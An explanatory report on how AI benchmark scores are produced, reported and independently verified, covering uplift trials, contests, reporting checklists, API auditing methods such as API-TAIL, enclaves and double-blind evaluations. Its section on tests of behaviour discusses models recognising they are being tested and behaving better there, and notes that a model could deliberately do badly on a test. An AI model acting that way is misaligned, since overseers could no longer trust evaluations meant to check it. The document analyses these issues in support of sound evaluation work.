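Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's economic effects. Benchmark designers often choose tasks because they are hard for the previous generation of models, rather than because they matter at work. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmark. Epoch AI's tasks avoid some of these problems, but there are only 11 of them, from a single organisation.

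### Do experts work faster with AI?

Partial work could still save an expert a lot of time. METR measured this directly in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

Almost nobody had expected the slowdown. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes forecasts that METR collected, in which economists predicted that tasks would take 39% less time and machine learning experts predicted 38% less. The developers overestimated the benefit too. A slowdown had seemed unlikely because the best models of the time could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified. But these developers were working on large projects they already knew well, to high standards that the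 benchmark's tests do not enforce.

The result is now old, and METR's attempt to update it ran into trouble. METR (2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten developers from the original trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
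| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers these new estimates unreliable because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably increased the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had ruled out AI.

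Suppose, for example, that AI saves 5% of the time on each of 70 tasks and 60% on each of another 30, for an average saving of 21.5%. If developers withhold 20 of the 30 tasks on which AI helps most, the average for the remaining 80 falls to about 12%. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger than its raw results indicate, but the data are very weak evidence of how much larger.

People's own estimates are easier to collect than trial results, but they are less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The earlier date falls within the period of the original trial, which measured a slowdown. Both findings could be true, since the trial measured speed rather than value and involved different people. But METR suspects that the survey estimates are too high. Its own staff gave the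 lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a design that does not require anyone to give up AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that a better model can save an expert time on at least one task. It does not show how either model compares with having no AI, and it comes from a task where progress is unusually easy to measure.

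Time saved on one step may also have little effect on the final product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code, without a matching increase in the software they released. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI halves that, the project takes only 20% less time.

On this evidence, AI seems to have slowed some experts down in early 2025 and probably speeds many of them up now. Nobody has a reliable figure for the current effect.

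### Contests with new questions

Contests avoid several weaknesses of company benchmarks, because the organisers write new questions and people attempt the same questions as the AI systems. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 final of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for universities, while the best human team solved 11. In July 2026, according to AFP, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned perfect scores.

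Leaked questions are a poor explanation for such results. But the contests are short, and a model that solves 12 out of 12 problems could still have a true success rate as low as 76% on problems of that kind. Companies can also choose which successes to announce, and contest problems are much tidier than most work.

Forecasting tournaments are harder still to game, because the answers do not exist yet when contestants submit their predictions. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a separate comparison on questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, which was a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Both teams faced the same questions,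 so easier questions cannot explain why the bots caught up.

Forecasts about AI have mostly been too cautious. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

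Todd predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Faulty questions may explain part of the miss, since Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in May. If Todd meant the main set of the old version, adjusting for the errors would raise the forecast to about 56%, which is still 38 points too low.

Revenue provides a check that does not depend on an answer key. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. What customers will pay is only loosely related to any particular ability, but this revenue makes it harder to dismiss the progress as a product of flawed tests.

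### Proofs that a computer can check

Benchmarks with answer keys can only include questions that someone has already answered. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) concludes from this that such benchmarks cannot measure the ability to create new insights, and considers it very unlikely that any benchmark could. The argument holds for benchmarks with answer keys, but some mathematical work can be graded without one. A program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, even if nobody knew beforehand whether the theorem was true.

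On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes formal proof. Readers can verify those results without access to the model or trust in OpenAI by running the checker and confirming that the formal statement matches the original problem. Human readers have to check the other manuscripts. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

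Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9.3%, but only OpenAI knows how it chose the problems and which attempts it counted. If it had first set aside another 1,000 that looked hopeless, including them would lower the rate to 7.4%, though the theorems would be just as true. The rate also depends on what OpenAI counted as "progress" on a problem, which is a looser standard than a solution.

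Few other fields have an automatic checker as good as the one in mathematics, and success on checkable tasks may not carry over to other work. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Tests of behaviour

Scores for how a model behaves are harder to interpret than scores for skill, partly because tests of behaviour often give conflicting results. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on different tests of bias, or of refusing harmful requests, often had correlations near zero or negative. This may be because "bias" covers several separate things, in which case the tests could all be sound and the shared label misleading.

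Some bias tests partly measure reasoning ability. A question in the bias benchmark BBQ describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that it can't be determined. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ followed reasoning scores more closely than it followed other bias scores. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model, so an apparent reduction in bias may really be an improvement in reasoning.

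A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which weakens tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A model that recognises a mathematics test still has to solve the problems, unless it has memorised the answers. It could deliberately do badly, which would make a low score less trustworthy, but a high score would still be evidence of skill. A test of behaviour is meant to show what the model does when it takes the situation to be real. If it recognises the test, good conduct is much weaker evidence of how it will act elsewhere.

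A formula makes the size of the effect clear:

measured rate = r·t + (1 − r)·u

Here, r is the share of test scenarios that the model recognises, t is how often it misbehaves in those, and u is how often it misbehaves in scenarios it takes to be real. Suppose that u is 5% and t is zero:

| Share of tests recognised (r) | Measured misbehaviour | Misbehaviour when the model thinks the situation is real |
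|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 4% | 5% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% |

A developer that replaced a model in the second row with one in the third would see misbehaviour in tests fall by three quarters, although behaviour outside the tests had not changed. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model might treat an obviously artificial scenario as a game and behave worse in it than it would with a real customer.

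When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's review of it, also describes more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. The model may have become better behaved, better at spotting simulations, or both. Counting how often it mentions a test would not show which, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

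## Better test design and reporting

Test makers and developers can fix many faults in published scores without releasing any model's weights. Test makers can define what they are measuring, check the answer key and protect the questions from leaks. Developers can publish how they ran each test. Most of these remedies take extra work or money, and some make others harder to carry out.

### Writing the questions

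A test maker should decide what to measure before writing any questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as advice for outside testers. It recommends defining the ability precisely, stating what the test leaves out, and measuring component skills separately. For example, a test of medical skill might cover choosing a diagnosis from a written case but not reading scans. This is narrower than "medical reasoning", but a doctor can tell what the score covers.

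New questions are better than ones borrowed from old exams and datasets, which were made for other purposes and which models may have trained on. But new questions are expensive to produce, and Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed took at least some material from earlier benchmarks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Expert authors also make mistakes, as the errors in FrontierMath's answer key showed, so someone else should check the questions before release. If 5% of the questions were faulty, a random sample of 59 would contain no faulty ones only 4.8% of the time (0.95^59). An auditor who finds no faults in such a sample can therefore be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 5%. This holds only if the check catches every fault, and Epoch AI's early checks of FrontierMath seem to have missed many.

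When a language model grades a test, the International Network recommends comparing its marks with human marks on a representative sample. It also warns that automatic grading can lead test makers to favour abilities that are easy for a machine to mark.

### Secret questions

Keeping test questions private reduces contamination. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, argues for withholding a large share of a test, since developers can use published questions to generate similar training data. Testers can also compare a model's scores on the public and secret parts to check for contamination.

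Comparing a model's scores on public and secret questions requires many questions. If 100 of a test's 400 questions are secret and a model gets about 80% right, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of 4.6 points, so it would have to be about 9 points to be statistically significant. Making half the questions secret lowers that threshold to about 8 points, so a small leak would still go unnoticed.

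The US standards agency, NIST, has started a programme called AITE that tests models on data they have not seen, as described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. According to Executive Gov, the first phase has three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and will accept only a few more tests and models.

Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding errors. Several independent teams found weak tests in SWE-bench because anyone could download the tasks and rerun the patches. Most of FrontierMath is private, and its errors were announced about 18 months after its release. Test makers can make errors easier to find by publishing a few sample questions and releasing old questions after replacing them.

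### Renewed questions

A test maker can also keep adding questions. LiveCodeBench, for example, sorts its problems by date, so a tester can choose ones newer than the model's training data.

Replacing a test's questions each year makes it harder to measure progress. If last year's model scored 70% on last year's questions and a new model scores 75% on this year's, the new questions may just be easier. The tester could run the old model on the new questions, but the model's owner may have withdrawn it. Repeating some old questions would also help compare the two years' scores, but those are the questions most likely to have leaked.

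Some researchers have tried a more ambitious way of renewing tests. People write questions that the best current model gets wrong, developers train a new model on both the old and new questions, and the cycle repeats. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt proved that models improve at first under this process, but that progress can stall after only three rounds, and that wrong labels make the problem worse.

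Wrong labels matter more as models improve. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and 2% of the labels are wrong. When the model gets 4% of questions wrong, about a third of its apparent mistakes are actually label errors. When it gets only 1% wrong, the share is about two thirds, so a process that collects its apparent mistakes will collect mostly bad labels.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt also found a branching version of the process that guarantees more progress but is much more complicated to run. Their findings are a reason for caution about tests that are also used as training data, but not a reason to avoid replacing a benchmark's questions every year.

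### Retiring a test

When a test stops being useful, its users need to know why. OpenAI set a fairly good example when it publicly explained why it was abandoning SWE-bench Verified, and again when it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. But it did not publish the list of broken tasks.

Retiring a test ends a long series of comparable results, so companies have a reason to keep using one they doubt. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement in April 2026 included a SWE-Bench Pro score with a footnote about evidence of memorization. A developer may also be tempted to retire a test on which its own models have stopped improving. Publishing the test's faults task by task would let others judge whether retiring it was fair.

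### A complete report of one score

Even a well-designed test produces a misleading score if readers don't know how the developer ran it. The following example is invented. A company announces, "Heron 2 scores 84% on PatchTest, up from 76% for Heron 1." PatchTest is a programming benchmark with 400 tasks. A complete report of the same result could look like this:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
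| Model version | heron-2-2026-11-02, through the public paid interface |
| Dates | November 3–5, 2026 |
| Prompts | Full text online, including hidden instructions |
| Scaffold | Company's own, version 1.4; command and file-editing tools; no internet access |
| Effort and limits | "High" effort; 60 minutes and 16 GB of memory per task |
| Attempts | Five per task; the score is the average |
| Omitted tasks | 20 of 400, which would not run on the company's computers; list online |
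| Errors | 38 of 1,900 attempts ended in a computer fault and counted as failures |
| Cost | $2,470, or $1.30 per attempt |
| Score | 84.0% (95% interval 80.8% to 87.2%) |
| Heron 1 in the same set-up | 81.5%, so Heron 2 leads by 2.5 points (−0.2 to +5.2) |
| Raw outputs | All 1,900 patches and logs, with the result for each task |

The 84% is correct, but most of the announced 8-point gain over Heron 1 comes from using a newer scaffold. Heron 1 scored 76% with an older one. When both models use the new scaffold, the gain shrinks to 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

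Readers can also work out how much the omitted tasks could change the score. On all 400 tasks, Heron 2 would score 79.8% if it failed the missing 20 every time and 84.8% if it always solved them. The computer faults may have made the model look less capable than it is, since leaving out those 38 attempts would raise the reported score to 85.7%.

### Existing standards

Several standards already cover parts of this record. The papers by Michaelov and colleagues and by Bean and colleagues include checklists for researchers. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out a standard for developers' reports on tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a voluntary draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, offers a shared file format for test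 results, described in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard have an audit trail.

| Standard | What it requires | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Michaelov and colleagues | Say whether the paper makes general claims about a model, whether the model is identifiable and stable, and whether enough information about it is available to support the claims | A proposal for conferences and journals |
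| Bean and colleagues | Follow eight recommendations, from defining the ability to analysing errors, and explain any skipped item | The International Network repeats several items almost word for word |
| STREAM | Meet 28 criteria on the threat, grading, test settings, results, human comparison and conclusions | Its creators have applied it to three developers' reports |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Define the goal, document the test settings, report uncertainty, share data and limit claims to what the evidence supports | The International Network built its advice on the draft |
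| *Every Eval Ever* | Record the source, model, settings and results in one file, with individual answers optional | More than 200,000 results by May 2026 |
| Ganhotra's audit trail | Publish audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, leak checks, remaining uncertainty and a second score on any cleaner subset | A proposal |

Bean and colleagues' checklist is mainly for people designing a test, while STREAM is for people reporting one. Michaelov and colleagues' checklist is the strictest about closed models. A paper that makes general claims about a model available only through a company's service would usually have to answer "no" to its question about stability, and then justify using the model.

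Ganhotra's rule also applies to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal programming test, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not disclose what was in the test or how it checked the tasks.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) endorses the draft's suggestions to publish full transcripts and results for each question, but argues that it should treat repeated runs as essential. A single run can't show whether an agent that succeeds 70% of the time always fails the same tasks, which its users could learn to avoid, or fails different ones each time. In the Princeton researchers' tests of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability barely improved.

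### How much developers report

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) provides the most detailed measurement of compliance. It applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. Together, the reports fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria counted, but each did much worse on its own. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best-documented test in Google's met 5 of 19. None of the reports included a sample question or stated what result would have disproved its conclusions.

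All three reports came out before STREAM, so these figures are a baseline and don't measure whether companies follow the standard. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti also helped write it, though they let the companies' safety teams comment on their judgments.

The choice of test format can hide progress. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1 on a virology test in which models pick one answer per question. The test's maker, SecureBio, later recommended a harder version in which models must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. STREAM's criteria include noting and explaining such differences from a test's standard method.

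*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured reporting on a much larger scale by using software to check the EvalEval Coalition's records. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of a few basic settings, such as the temperature and the limit on answer length. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside tester, the outside testers had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers none.

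The zero probably overstates how secretive developers are. The coalition collects many of its records from leaderboards and test logs, so it may miss a setting that a developer mentions only in a footnote or system card. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed effort settings and numbers of runs for SWE-bench Verified. Still, a setting in a footnote is of little use to someone comparing hundreds of models.

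Raw outputs can also reveal faults that the scores don't show. Batzner and colleagues reran tests of three models and compared the results with published records. On one reasoning test, the published answers from a Pythia model were empty and had scored zero. In their rerun, the model produced answers and scored low, but above zero.

### Are checklists worth the trouble?

Critics of checklists worry, with some reason, that companies will fill them in mechanically and that the work will delay releases. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a thorough report on a bad test could meet every criterion. Conference badges for well-prepared code have not guaranteed that the code runs. ISED warns that overly rigid standards could encourage gaming. McCaslin and colleagues also note that companies already test models and write reports under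 intense time pressure. Reuel and colleagues add that earlier forms of this kind duplicated work and saw little use.

Supporters can reply that testers already have most of this information. The software that runs a benchmark requires the model's name, the prompts, the settings and the number of attempts. It usually logs the outputs and errors, and it can calculate the interval. Batzner and colleagues provide programs that convert the logs of three popular testing tools into their shared format. In the invented report on Heron 2, a person would have to write only one item in the basic record, the explanation for the omitted tasks.

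This reply is convincing for settings and logs, but not for everything in these standards. Running Heron 1 again would cost money, and auditing a grader or defending a test's validity takes experts' time. These items are also the easiest to fill in mechanically, because anyone can write a paragraph claiming that a test is valid. Publishing the settings automatically would leave people more time for this harder work.

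Publishing raw outputs can also conflict with keeping questions secret, since a transcript usually reveals the question. A developer can partly avoid this by numbering the questions and publishing only whether the model got each one right. Outsiders could then compare models question by question without seeing the test, but they could not check the grading. For dangerous material, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

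## Independent checks of closed models

Readers have to rely on the company that wrote a test report, even a complete one, though outsiders can check some of the report without seeing the model's weights. Anyone can test the public service, but confirming which model produced a score usually requires the company's cooperation, and sometimes special hardware or a mathematical proof.

### Testing through the public service

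Anyone with an account can rerun a public benchmark on a closed model. Epoch AI does this regularly, and its GPQA-Diamond scores were close to those the developers reported. But a rerun doesn't show that the provider used the model it billed for. A provider can save money by sending some requests to a smaller model or to a quantised copy, which has weights rounded to fewer digits.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat the question as a hypothesis test. For any prompt x, a model gives each possible reply y some probability. The null hypothesis, which the tester keeps unless the evidence contradicts it, is that the provider is honest:

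P_service(y | x) = P_named(y | x) for every prompt x

The tester collects replies from the service and compares them with replies from a trusted copy of the named model. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

Simpler checks are easy to defeat. Asking a model its name fails if the provider has given it hidden instructions to answer falsely. Cai and colleagues also trained programs to recognise models by their writing style. In earlier research, this method had distinguished unrelated models about 98% of the time, but the programs were right only about 50% of the time when distinguishing quantised copies from the originals, which is no better than guessing. A provider can defeat benchmark tests by sending well-known benchmark questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

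*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary requests to avoid alerting the provider. For each prompt, the test collects one reply from the service and many from a trusted copy of the named model, then ranks all the replies by how unlikely their words are for that model. If the service is running the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If its replies keep landing near one end, the service is probably running something else.

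### How API-TAIL detects a substitute

Honest providers also run the same model at different temperatures, add hidden instructions or discourage repeated words, often without saying so. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a broader null hypothesis, under which a provider is honest if any legitimate set-up of the named model could have produced its replies.

The tester sends 200 prompts, collects one reply to each, and runs the named model locally to find the probability of every token in the replies. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprise. Each reply then gets a score:

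z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / √(variance of the surprise)

Suppose a reply has 30 tokens, and both the expected surprise and its variance are 1 per token. If the actual surprise averages 1.6, then z = (48 − 30)/√30, or about 3.3.

Changing the temperature shifts the scores of all the replies together. The tester corrects for this by finding the temperature at which the scores average about zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. Mei and colleagues set a limit on this count by running the named model in 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups. For each set-up, they found the count that honest tests exceeded no more than 5% of the time. They used the highest of these counts as the limit, which was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200.

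They tried the method on services offering two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. For 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%, and below 1% for most. A test cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. The table gives the method's power, its chance of catching a dishonest provider, for some of the substitutes, with short replies of up to 30 tokens and long ones of up to 400.

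| Named model | Substitute | Replies | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Long | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | Short | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
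| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |

When 10% of replies came from a substitute, API-TAIL had power of at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations tested. Adapted versions of two older methods, including Zhu and colleagues' ranking test, detected none of the main substitutes at that rate when required to allow for the same honest variation.

The last row shows a serious weakness. When the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its own developer, API-TAIL almost never detected it, and doubling the number of requests did not help. A positive result also does not prove cheating. One provider openly adds its own instructions to the model, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of tests with short replies and 99% with long ones.

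### Why this does not work for closed models

API-TAIL requires the named model's weights to calculate the probabilities. Zhu and colleagues also limit their method to open-weight models. Only the owner of a closed model has a trusted copy, so the company under suspicion would have to supply the reference for the comparison.

Outsiders can still look for inconsistencies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines companies that resell access to closed models without disclosing where they get it. It identifies 17 such services and tests 24 access points from three of them, looking for patterns in the replies that match a model other than the one advertised. Researchers can also test an official service twice, a month apart, to detect unannounced changes.

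None of this can establish that an official service runs the model described in its system card, because outsiders have no verified replies from that model to compare against. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for examining AI companies, adds that researchers need to better understand how reliably such methods detect changed weights.

### Testing before release

Some evaluators get access to a model before the public does. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos when Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the institute was the only non-American evaluator with access, and that within a week it published a warning that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. The institute also works with OpenAI, but its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*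 describes both collaborations as voluntary.

METR and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, also test some models before release, mainly for safety. Epoch AI usually runs its benchmarks after release. Early access is still unusual, and *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that independent auditors typically have access only to the public interface.

A more ambitious proposal is for an outside evaluator to run the tests behind every score that a company publishes at a launch. The company would provide a nearly final model at least a week in advance and name the tests it wanted. The evaluator would use a standard set-up, add the company's preferred scaffold if asked, and publish all the results. This would stop companies from changing their methods between releases. But a company could still pick tests on which its model does well, so the evaluator would also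 need a fixed list.

Supporters of independent checks compare them to crash testing. Euro NCAP has published independent safety ratings for cars since 1997. Manufacturers first complained that no car could earn the top rating, but Volvo earned it five months later. Participation is voluntary, and companies take part because good ratings sell cars. The comparison is weaker for AI evaluations done before a launch, because the evaluator has to test whatever the company provides, while a crash tester can buy the same car from a dealer as any other customer.

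Accounting offers a more cautionary precedent. Outside audits were not enough while auditors depended on the companies they checked. After a series of corporate scandals, the United States created a board in 2002 to supervise the auditors.

### Time, money and control over publication

A week is enough to run many benchmarks. Suppose a test has 500 programming tasks and the evaluator makes five 30-minute attempts at each. That is 1,250 hours of work, but with 50 attempts running at once it would take just over a day. Investigating the results takes longer. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified needed at least six engineers per task. An evaluator who finds a fault just before a launch may have no time to fix the test and run it again.

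Companies can also control what evaluators publish. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that this was not true of its other reports. Reviewing a report for trade secrets is reasonable, but a company that can withhold approval could also block an embarrassing result. An agreement made before testing could limit the review to specific secrets and guarantee that the scores are published.

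Funding creates a similar problem. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer has a reason to avoid offending that developer. The proposal for third-party launch scores would rely on non-profit evaluators with several funders and no company representatives on their boards. That would help, but a company could still withhold early access from a critical evaluator.

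Companies also have good reasons to limit access. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that a model's weights are worth a lot of money and that a thief could misuse them. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts, some from the leading AI companies, about how to give evaluators access safely. Giving every evaluator a copy of the weights would add risk for little benefit, because most benchmark scores require only the model's replies. The case for sharing weights is stronger for research on how a model works internally.

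Even a well-funded evaluator with plenty of time may be unable to confirm that the company released the model it tested. The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was different from the one it presented in December 2024. An evaluator can rerun the benchmark after the launch, but on a test of 500 tasks, two separate scores near 80% must differ by about 5 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing saved replies with new ones may detect changes that the score misses, but when Cai and colleagues tried one such method on quantised versions of smaller models, it detected the change less than 20% of the time.

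### Linking a score to one set of weights

Cryptography can make it much harder to switch models. A company can publish a hash of its model's weights, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The hash therefore commits the company to one set of weights without revealing them.

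A published hash of a model's weights does not prove that the company's service is using those weights, but an enclave can provide that evidence. An enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that the computer's operator cannot read or alter the contents. The chip signs a statement identifying the software in the enclave, and outsiders can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

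Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to link a benchmark score to the answers that customers later receive:

1. The company and the auditor start an enclave and check the chip's signed statement against the published software.
2. The company uploads its encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and grading code. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
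3. The enclave calculates hashes of the weights and the test, runs the test and produces a score.
4. The chip signs a record containing both hashes and the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
5. When a customer later uses the model, a new enclave compares the hash of its weights with the log and shuts down if they differ. If they match, it returns the answer with a signed record linking it to the audited model and its score.

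In 2025 this was slow and expensive. The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an unprotected graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. (The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but the cost table shows that this compares an ordinary processor without an enclave to a graphics chip.)

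The enclave also had too little memory for the original model, so the team made a quantised copy. The copy scored 51.4% on a sample of MMLU questions, compared with 58.9% for the original running on the graphics chip. A certificate for the copy would have understated what the original could do.

Newer chips have removed most of the slowdown from this protection. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models with and without protection on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Protection reduced speed by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but the loss could reach 30% to 40% with standard software. They measured only speed, not whether the protection could withstand an attack.

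A company could also use this method without revealing its weights or moving them to the auditor's computers. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a design in which the software that serves the model is public. This software calculates a hash of the secret weights and includes it in the chip's signed statement. A separate certificate lists the benchmark scores for that hash.

### A trial with Gemini

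In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced the first double-blind test of a leading company's closed model. Google could not see the questions, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks, supplied one set of questions, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied another. AVERI, a non-profit founded by OpenAI's former policy chief, Miles Brundage, ran the MLCommons test and graded the replies.

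This greatly reduces the risk that private questions will leak to the model's owner. An earlier trial in 2024 used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five questions from a public dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Anthropic and the UK institute ran that trial with the non-profit's software, which was also used in the Gemini test.

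The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), describes the set-up more cautiously than the announcement does. Ideally, each side checks that the other's hidden code can call only harmless functions, so that the code cannot copy anything out of the enclave. Google's engineers could not rewrite all of Gemini's code to meet this condition, so the evaluators could not inspect everything. The evaluators also could not rebuild part of the software to confirm that it matched the published source. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's statement. AVERI knew the code inspection was incomplete and accepted the set-up.

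The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. An enclave's guarantees depend on the cloud company and the chip maker not working together to break them, and in this trial Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test. An independent cloud provider would have made the evidence stronger, but Google would then have had to trust another company's computers with Gemini's weights.

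Unlike Schnabl and colleagues' design, the trial also had no step linking the tested weights to the public Gemini service. Enclaves can't show whether the questions are good, whether similar ones were in the training data, or how many versions the company tested privately before choosing one. A public log could help with the last problem if the company had to record every attempt.

Trask and colleagues write that the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. That may be right for small models, but the largest ones run across many machines, and nobody in this group has yet shown that the method works at that scale.

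### Proving the calculation itself

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash but also lets the company prove facts about calculations that use the weights. The auditor sends a prompt and receives an answer with a proof. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a version with a separate proof for each layer of the model. The auditor accepts the answer only if every proof is valid and the layers connect correctly.

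Much of the work is proving that a long sum has a particular total. Multiplying tables of numbers, which is most of what a language model does, produces many such sums. A method called sumcheck lets the auditor confirm a total without adding every term. Suppose the terms are the values of f(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy when x and y are each 0 or 1. They are 0, 1, 2 and 6, and the company says they add up to 9.

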